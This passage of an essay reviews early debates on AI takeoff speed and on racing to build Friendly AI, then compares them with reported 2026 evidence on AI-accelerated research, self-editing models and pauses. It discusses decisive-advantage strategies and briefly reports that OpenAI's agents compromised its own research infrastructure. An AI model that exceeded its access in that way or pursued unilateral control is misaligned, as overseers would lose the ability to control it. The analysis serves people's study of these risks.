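Yudkowsky used the argument to choose between three kinds of strategy. A *unanimous* strategy needs everybody to cooperate, a *majoritarian* one needs most people to, and a *local* one needs only enough talent and money in one place. If there is a first-mover effect, it is not enough for most AI projects to be careful, because one careless project can destroy everyone. A single careful team could be enough, but it has to succeed on its first try and before anybody builds AI to a lower standard.

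He also thought a local strategy was much more practical, because raising $100 million is easier than changing global politics. His own institute was spending about $500,000 a year in 2011, so $100 million would have funded it for 200 years at that rate.

This strategy depends on the second half of the fifth step. Suppose a single unfriendly AI could destroy the world, but a Friendly AI could not stop others from building an unfriendly one. Even if each new project had a 95% chance of being safe, the chance that 20 in a row were all safe would be only 36%. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. The first mover's power therefore makes the situation dangerous, but a small team would have no hope of fixing it without that power.

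Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps were likely but did not want a plan that would do harm if none occurred. He argued that a team that had prepared for a first-mover effect could switch to helping most AI projects become Friendly. This works for theory, which anyone can use, but less well for the rest of the plan, because a small group that has spent years working in private to get ahead may find it hard to persuade everyone else to cooperate.

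### Hanson and the history of tools

Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Vinge in 1998, debated the speed of a takeoff with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. MIRI published their collected posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It planned to keep its main improvements secret until it could suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson agreed that tools can improve each other, but he thought bursts of such improvement usually ran out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

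He then gave a real example that came fairly close. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart understood in detail what these tools would look like, and led a skilled team that used its tools to make better ones. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. The tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves.

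Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community that builds and uses the tools. A small team cannot easily produce all these small insights in private.

Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the leading competitor gets ahead. A runaway leader is more likely, for example, if early wins make later wins easier or if a design depends on a few crucial choices. Other factors, such as leaks, shared standards and firms' need for each other's products, keep competitors closer together. He thought leaks had become much more common over time. One form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any others, whereas farming and industry spread to many groups.

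This argument is strong for ordinary tools. Suppose, for example, that ten teams each make 100 discoveries a year and half of each team's discoveries leak to all the others.

| Situation | Discoveries the first team can use each year | Discoveries each other team can use |
|---|---|---|
| All ten teams leak | 550 | 550 |
| The first team stops its own leaks | 550 | 500 |
| The first team has an AI that makes 10,000 discoveries a year, and half leak | 10,450 | 5,500 |
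| The first team has the same AI, and nothing leaks | 10,450 | 500 |

A secretive team of people gets an advantage of only 10%. The AI makes the possible advantage much larger, but the leader still needs secrecy to get far ahead. If half the AI's discoveries leak, the leader has less than twice as many discoveries to work with as its rivals.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's list and added some of his own. The most important was *recursivity*, how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to produce more. He thought recursivity and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A better computer mouse helps an engineer a little, but it doesn't improve the engineer's brain. Yudkowsky also pointed out that several competitors can use the same good design, whereas an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the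 internet can then keep other AIs off them.

Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity, and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. So the two men largely agreed on which factors mattered but disagreed on how large they would be for AI.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also trusted different evidence. Hanson relied on the history of farming, industry and competing companies, which provides many cases and fairly good records. Yudkowsky thought farming set too low a standard and compared AI with the origin of life and the rise of human brains.

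Both comparisons have a serious gap. Chimpanzees could not copy human genes or hire human engineers, whereas a rival AI company can steal code and offer researchers higher salaries. And no tool in Hanson's economic history took over the work of inventing better tools. If an AI project depends mostly on discoveries by its staff and the wider research community, Hanson's evidence is the better guide. It becomes less relevant as the AI does more of the research itself, particularly if the project can keep the results secret.

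Yudkowsky also objected to Hanson's use of "unfriendly" for a future in which one competitor dominates all the others, because Yudkowsky used that word for an AI's goals and behaviour. A mind could be more powerful than all others and still not hurt people or order them about. Hanson reworded his post. Someone who wants to avoid domination will prefer many equal competitors, while someone mainly worried about bad goals may prefer a single good winner.

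### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, took it as given that the first AI would be extremely powerful, and asked how careful the teams competing to build it would be. Their model has five parts:

- Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
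- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With *e* at 0, a team doesn't care who wins. With *e* at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

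The variable *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is 1, dropping all precautions adds as much to a team's score as the whole difference in skill between the worst possible team and the best.

Suppose two teams, with *µ* and *e* both equal to 1, don't know how capable either of them is, and both start with a safety of 0.8. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. Half the time it would have won anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team cuts safety, and the other team does the same. They stop at 0.5, where the gain equals the loss.

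This is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The general formula is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), capped at 1. In this example, the chance of disaster is 50%.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 60% |
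| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, lower enmity always makes the race safer, and additional teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

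Armstrong and colleagues found, surprisingly, that information makes the race more dangerous. The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, since research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A team that learns it is weak has more reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader may discover that a rival is close behind.

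In the public case, the best team always wins, but the size of its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. The formula gives the leader a safety of 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If the second team accepts defeat, it gets 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to about 0.2, which would also give it about 0.2, so it would gain nothing. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would have a reason to overtake it. This is a mathematical version of Hassabis and Bostrom's shared idea that a lead gives a project time for precautions.

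The model supports Bostrom's case for joint projects and OpenAI's promise to stop and assist, because both reduce the number of teams. It gives less support to founding a new laboratory out of distrust of the leader. With *e* at 0.5, *µ* at 1 and no information, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33%. The founders of such a laboratory would object that they are more careful than the others. The model doesn't allow for this difference, because its teams all have the same preferences, though it does suggest that being more careful would make them less likely to win.

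The model also leaves out a good deal else:

- The teams cannot pause, sign a treaty or learn from a small accident before a large one.
- Every team knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds. Real teams can be wrong about this, and the most optimistic one may go furthest.
- Safety always slows a team down. If customers want an AI that reliably follows instructions, some safety work may help a team win.
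- People outside the teams do not appear at all, although a disaster would kill them too.

Armstrong and colleagues mentioned possible refinements, such as vaguer information and levels of enmity that vary between pairs of teams. The percentages are therefore useful only for comparing one case with another, not as forecasts for real companies.

There is also relatively little historical evidence about whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe, according to Shulman (2011). Shulman's example is the development of the atomic bomb, when physicists considered whether an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Early calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to choose between giving up a decisive weapon and accepting a serious risk to the world. A more formal analysis came only after the tests.

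### Wei Dai's case against trying to be first

In 2004 Wei Dai, the cryptography expert whom Karnofsky later quoted, suggested that the Singularity Institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and exploring other routes to the Singularity. MIRI gave up its plan mainly because alignment turned out to be so hard. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Dai argued that people had enough reasons to reject the plan beforehand, even if alignment had been technically easy.

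Dai's first reason was that he thought it was a bad idea to put new or controversial philosophy into a powerful AI, especially against a deadline. A team building a Friendly AI to shape the whole future has to take a position on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. For instance, the team may have to decide whether the AI should look for moral facts or work out what people would want after more thought. Yudkowsky believed he had largely answered such questions, but Dai thought he was overconfident.

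A reader asked whether someone who considers academic philosophy a broken field should still care what most philosophers think. He partly answered his own question by pointing out that other people being wrong does not make you right.

Second, Dai worried about *illegible* safety problems, which are hard to notice or to explain to others. If a design has 20 such problems and a small team has a 90% chance of finding each one, the team will find all of them only about 12% of the time. Even published security proofs, which anyone can check, have turned out to be wrong years later. A small team working quickly and in secret would be tackling a much harder problem with less outside help. Dai concluded that a sufficiently careful team would never switch the AI on, making the plan pointless, and that it would be reckless for a less careful team to carry it out.

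The last two of these reasons would apply even to a perfect design. If the plan worked, a small group would at some point have the power to change or destroy the world, and most people would not have agreed to this if they had known about it. Dai compared the plan with a 2025 public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. His fifth objection was that the plan predictably inspired others to join the race.

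In the comments, Steven Byrnes argued the other side, partly as devil's advocate. He accepted that Dai's first four reasons described very bad things, but thought there was basically no hope of avoiding them. If superintelligence depends more on ideas than on computing power, he argued, someone will eventually build it. An international project might follow a fairer procedure, but it would still have to rely on uncertain philosophy, could miss hidden problems, and would give a few people enormous power. He had understood the case for the institute's plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse, and listing the plan's faults is not enough to answer that case.

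Another commenter challenged Dai's choice between pointless and reckless, arguing that a team can try to solve the problem, use the solution if it finds one, and build nothing if it does not. MIRI did stop when its research went badly, which is good evidence that a small team can abandon a failed approach. However, MIRI's ideas were a long way from working, so it never had to decide whether to stop with a design that almost worked. Dai thought this was lucky, because in that case MIRI might well have gone ahead and destroyed the world.

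MIRI researchers also came to consider a less ambitious use for a lead. One commenter recalled that around 2016 the aim changed from an AI that would run the world in everyone's interest to a limited one that would do just enough to stabilise it. Another remembered discussions at MIRI about using such an AI to melt all graphics processors, the chips that train AI systems. People disagree about how far MIRI meant to do this itself and how far it was advising whoever built such an AI first. Dai thought the narrower aim depended on fewer philosophical assumptions, but it had the practical problem that people would start making new chips the next day.

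### Making people more intelligent first

As an alternative, Dai proposed improving human intelligence before building a superhuman AI. In his 2011 post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, he suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with the ability of the mathematician John von Neumann, while others tried to delay all significant AI work. Vinge had listed biological improvement as one of his four routes to the Singularity, and Dai credited him with the idea.

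Dai argued that people below some level of intelligence have practically no chance of building a Friendly AI. He thought people seemed barely intelligent enough to build an unfriendly one, and that it would be quite a coincidence if both tasks needed the same level. He expected builders of middling ability to be the most likely to build an unfriendly AI by accident, because less capable people could not build a superintelligence at all and more capable ones would be better at avoiding mistakes.

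One reader replied that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the same species invented both windmills and space shuttles. Dai answered that he was thinking of the next 100 years at most, because copied or enhanced human minds would probably exist by then anyway. That may not be enough time for knowledge to make up for a lack of intelligence.

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky said he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a Friendly AI first, but he would not wait for them. He argued that working on Friendly AI would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than human enhancement, whereas waiting could be fatal if AI was easier. Dai thought this left out an important case, in which unfriendly AI was about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI was much harder. Work on Friendly AI would then take resources away from enhancement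 and might help somebody build an unfriendly AI sooner.

Timing was a serious problem for Dai's plan. A child born in 2012 would have been 16 in 2028, and Legg gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by then. The plan therefore needed a long delay in AI research, but Yudkowsky thought it would be very difficult to get enough people to agree to one. Dai replied in part that the attempt to build Friendly AI was making a delay harder, since an organisation trying to build AI cannot easily campaign against it.

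Byrnes doubted that the children would help even if they grew up in time. Most of today's geniuses do not work on AI safety, and he thought they had done more for unfriendly AI than for Friendly AI. More geniuses might speed up both. Dai had argued in 2011 that more intelligent people would see the danger more clearly and be less tempted to save effort on safety. Neither had much evidence about how people that intelligent would behave. Dai also suggested publicising the danger and trying to slow AI down, which did not depend on how such people would behave.

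A commenter who had worked on these questions for years suggested a compromise, that nobody should build AGI, but if somebody is going to do it anyway, it might be right to build it first, provided you have a way to make it safe. Dai would not endorse even this, because people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. Musk, Hassabis, Brockman and Sutskever could all have accepted the compromise and kept racing. Musk distrusted Hassabis, and within two years of OpenAI's launch, Brockman and Sutskever were worried about what Musk would do with an AGI.

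## How the forecasts and strategies compare with events up to 2026

By November 2026 the largest AI companies were using their own models for a growing share of their research, which is close to the start of the process the early groups expected. Nobody had publicly shown a machine that redesigns itself into a superintelligence. The early groups were mostly wrong about when this process would happen and who would carry it out, and their forecast of what happens once it is under way is still largely untested.

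### The dates

| Forecast | Made in | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: a useful artificial brain between about 1972 and 1989 | 1959 | Much too early |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, before the end of the century | 1965 | Too early |
| Vinge: the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and a surprise if it arrived after 2030 | 1993 | The 30 years have passed, but 2030 has not |
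| Yudkowsky: AI in 2020 at the current rate of progress | 2000 | Too early for the kind of mind he meant |
| Goertzel: a first version within two years, which would start rewriting its own code a few years later | 2001 | Much too early |
| Legg: human-level AI with a chance of 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050 | 2011 | Still open |
| Sutskever: perhaps a real chance of AGI in six to eight years | 2017 | The period has passed, but he gave only a chance |

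The table omits Yudkowsky's targets of 2005 and 2010 because they were deadlines, not forecasts. Vinge and Legg have done best, partly because they gave wide ranges, which are harder to get wrong.

Legg has hardly moved his date. According to a summary of Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he still gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. This is a bolder forecast than it was in 2011. If his original probability is assumed to rise steadily between 2018 and 2028, the chance of human-level AI by 2025 was 38%. Since human-level AI had not arrived by then, the chance of it arriving by 2028 should have fallen to about 19%. Recent progress must have impressed Legg enough to keep him at 50%, unless "minimal AGI" is a much easier target than his original one.

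### The route, the cost and the rivals

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both meant to design a mind part by part. The leading models of 2026 are instead large neural networks. Their developers write the training procedure, and the networks learn most of their abilities from data. DeepMind's approach was much closer to this from the start, because its agents learned to play games from the screen image and the score.

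The early groups also underestimated the cost. Good thought a machine that could design its successor might cost $100 million, and Yudkowsky later considered the same sum enough for a serious local project. In 2017, OpenAI's founders still expected all the hardware for AGI to cost less than $10 billion. The industry has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing for advanced models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. That is at least 2,000 times Good's figure, although the spending is spread across many companies and nobody knows how much of it was necessary.

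Yudkowsky's first plan, to sell companies an AI that understood computer code, looks better than the private project that replaced it. Coding agents are now a major product, and the companies that sell them also use them to build their next models. He was wrong, though, about how such a program would work and how far volunteers could develop it.

He also expected one project to pull far ahead, whereas Hanson expected rivals to stay fairly close. So far Hanson has been right. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a site where people vote on models' answers, calculated with a rating system borrowed from chess. In March 2026, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the usual formula, Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that voters prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. DeepSeek, a Chinese company 79 points behind Anthropic,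 would win about 39% of comparisons between the two.

These votes cover public models and everyday questions. A company could have a much better private model, or a lead in automated research that doesn't show up in conversation. Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens after an AI passes some threshold, so a close race before then doesn't refute it.

### How much AI research AI does

Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that AI's help with research was a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but not the same as an AI updating its own code completely autonomously (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI had published an article on recursive self-improvement that used the abbreviation "RSI" without explaining it, and the blogger Willison (2026) joked that RSI was the company's "new AGI".

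The best public figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's main figures are in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). OpenAI's are from *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and a November update, which Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes.

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code Anthropic merges that its model Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Ignores how important the code is |
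| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Measures quantity, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain |
| Anthropic researchers' estimates of their output compared with having no AI | 4 times (median of 130 people, March 2026) | People tend to overestimate this |
| Claude's success on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude is also the judge |
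| Agents' working time at OpenAI | 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work in August 2026 | Measures effort, not results |
| OpenAI agents' success on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March 2026 and 35% in October | Researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over |

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) explains that the figure in the fifth row measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many people they can replace. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded over six months needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March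 2028.

The agents do best when someone has already set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code faster. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that real training would not speed up by the same amount.

In another test, agents had to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing and 800 hours of combined working time. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

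A model's skill at choosing what to do is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked its models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the first result alone greatly overstates Claude's judgement.

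Infobae reports that when OpenAI's researchers were asked where their main ideas came from, those who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. One had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

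### From faster research to an explosion

Speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If AI makes half of the research work eight times faster and the other half no faster, research overall goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the first half took no time at all, research would go at most twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The limit rises only if AI takes over the remaining work too.

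METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published an outside estimate of the total effect at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Știrile ProTV, METR spent 11 weeks on it, using interviews, confidential research and data on unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

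If METR is right about the 80%, AI accounted for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one. This is a large effect, but outsiders cannot check it properly. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, because it might help competitors. Anthropic was also about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The Singularity Institute gave a similar reason for secrecy in 2011, though it had produced far less.

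A one-time increase in speed is not enough for the explosion that Good described. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one in the first year, and consider three ways it could continue:

| What happens after the first year | Pace in the fifth year | Progress in five years, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| The pace stays the same | 1.9 | 9.5 |
| Each increase in the pace is half the one before | 2.7 | 12.3 |
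| The pace is multiplied by 1.9 every year | 24.8 | 50.2 |

Only the third row looks like an intelligence explosion, but all three rows have the same first year, and METR had little more than a year of data. The 2026 evidence is strong that AI helps people build better AI, but much weaker on whether the returns shrink or grow.

Direct tests of self-improvement have had more modest results. Wen's survey of the research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones. But no study had established unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a system called AIDE² ran for eight days without supervision and produced seven successive improved versions. The later versions also did better on tasks they had not seen before, but nobody showed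 that they were better at designing their own successors.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a result closer to Yudkowsky's original picture. Researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere let a model edit its own weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The best edit raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In eight reported sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Nobody seems to have replicated the result yet.

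These experiments use far fewer resources than a big company has, so they may understate what is possible. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, and one OpenAI researcher told the company that he had no confidence that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long. People who expect an explosion can reasonably cite the trend, but nobody has yet measured the part that matters most.

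### Whether the early groups started the race

MIRI was especially worried about careless competitors, but Wei Dai argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that its plan to build a Friendly AI inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. He also thinks the plan made it very hard for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money.

Steven Byrnes replied that Dai was combining Yudkowsky's decision to try to build a Friendly AI with his decision to tell many people that superintelligence was coming and would be extremely important. Byrnes doubted that the attempt to build one did much to speed up the race, since Yudkowsky could have given talks and introduced people without it. He thought the publicity probably did bring AI closer, but it also helped create the field of alignment research. He still leaned towards publicity, which Dai had also once favoured,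 because people should generally be told when their lives are at risk.

The evidence varies a good deal from one link to the next:

- **Yudkowsky and Legg.** Yudkowsky's talk in 2000 was probably not essential, since Legg would have met the idea of AGI at Webmind anyway. Yudkowsky was not yet warning people about AI at that time, so the talk was not really a warning that backfired.
- **Yudkowsky and DeepMind's money.** The introduction to Thiel is the clearest case of practical help, because hardly anyone else wanted to invest at the time.
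- **DeepMind and OpenAI.** The founders' emails about Google make this link strong, but the Singularity Institute is at most an indirect cause of it.
- **Yudkowsky and OpenAI.** In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprints the tweet.

Altman ought to know why he started OpenAI, but he wrote this more than seven years later and may have been teasing the man he was writing about, who was publicly accusing people like him of endangering everyone. The emails from 2015 are better evidence of his reasons at the time, and in those described earlier he talks about Google. He had also read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so the early groups probably influenced him in more than one way.

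None of these links shows that someone started a company because MIRI was trying to build an AI. One reader asked Dai for evidence of that, and the thread contains no answer. So the record mostly supports Byrnes, although the two decisions he distinguishes were not entirely separate in practice, because the Singularity Summit, where Hassabis met Yudkowsky, was also a way to raise money and recruit people for Friendly AI.

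The introductions may have brought AGI forward by a few years, but it is hard to say how many. Google and Facebook were already hiring AI researchers when DeepMind needed money, and cheaper computing would have helped any company that trained large networks. If a company with no interest in the danger would otherwise have led the field, helping worried people to go first could have been worthwhile even if it made AI arrive somewhat sooner. Legg brought that concern to DeepMind. He told TIME that, at a time when many found the subject "completely bonkers", he often talked to people about AGI and its risks to see how they reacted.

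Dai's claim about calls for a pause is harder to check. He suspects that Yudkowsky's optimism about Friendly AI also discouraged work on increasing human intelligence, but says he has no direct evidence. Another commenter remembered people telling him that MIRI must already be working on increasing human intelligence. If he remembered correctly, some of the neglect came from a misunderstanding of MIRI's work.

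### Critics of the community's ideas

People outside these groups have also traced the industry's ambitions to them, usually with less sympathy. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) called Yudkowsky one of the key figures behind the industry's ideas and accused him of mistaking an ordinary obsession with death for fear of a technological god. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality, according to Farrell (2025) in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*.

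The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a broader argument in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, that discriminatory attitudes persist in them, and that talk of "safe AGI" helps companies avoid responsibility for present harms. They also argue that nobody can properly test a system as vaguely defined as AGI, and that researchers should build systems for specific tasks instead.

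Some evidence supports this history. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Goertzel all took part in the extropians' discussions, and Dai later proposed using embryo selection to produce more geniuses. But parents choosing embryos is different from a government deciding who may have children, and defenders of transhumanism reject coercion. They also complain that the acronym lumps together people with very different politics. The early groups did not agree on strategy, since Goertzel wanted to publish the code for general AI and MIRI now wants nobody to build a superintelligence.

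The history of an idea also doesn't determine whether it is true. A self-improving AI could be dangerous even if the first people to say so had objectionable views. Gebru and Torres's point about testing doesn't depend on this history, and it is fairly close to Karnofsky's objection that nobody could safely test a Friendly AI before relying on it. MIRI would presumably agree that nobody should build AGI at present, though mainly because it expects AGI to kill everyone.

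### Slowing down in 2026

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran its training environments and restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, though some other research continued. So a leading company did pause, but after an incident, whereas DeepMind's founders had hoped to slow down when a design began to look dangerous.

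A company that pauses briefly loses relatively little ground to its rivals. Anthropic says the length of task AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. If a company paused while a rival kept up that pace, the length of task the rival's AI could complete would grow by about 8% in two weeks and eightfold in a year. A company can therefore pause to fix a fault much more easily than it can pause to solve alignment.

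OpenAI also published what happened to its computing power when it restricted one type of model. On 7 August it found early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on it to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing that Astra-class models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but the amount that other models used rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Limits on one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory down unless they also cover how it uses the spare processors.

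*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to make safety rules mandatory. According to Huxiu, Pachocki also said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed responsibly. His essay came out the same weekend as OpenAI's report on how AI was speeding up its research. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, but it kept its March 2028 target for an automated researcher.

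Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. It thought a pause by one company would mainly change which company was ahead. Unlike OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful rival, this one requires the others to stop as well. It is easier to keep, but if every company makes the same promise, none has to stop until somebody builds a way to verify that the others have stopped.

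Anthropic thinks that will be difficult. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continues could take the lead. Developers in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. In 1986, Drexler had rejected AI treaties because nobody could inspect intangible software. AI has cost more to develop than the early groups expected, which makes this problem somewhat easier than they thought, since inspectors are more likely to find a huge data centre than a few programmers with a cluster of ordinary computers. But this advantage would shrink if better algorithms let people train dangerous models on less hardware.

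In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose researchers include the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a longer delay. According to Axios' *First look*, the United States and China would agree to a verified slowdown that put off superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly, and the transition would take perhaps a decade instead of a year. This proposal is less drastic than MIRI's call for a halt, and it would leave several developers in place instead of a single project with a decisive lead.

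Kokotajlo wants the companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. Bostrom had warned that sharing code and scientific ideas narrows the gap between rivals and leaves less time for precautions. The plan can avoid this problem only if the slowdown holds, because a company that broke the agreement would start with nearly everything its competitors knew. The researchers admit that governments may not listen, but Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending what would actually be good.
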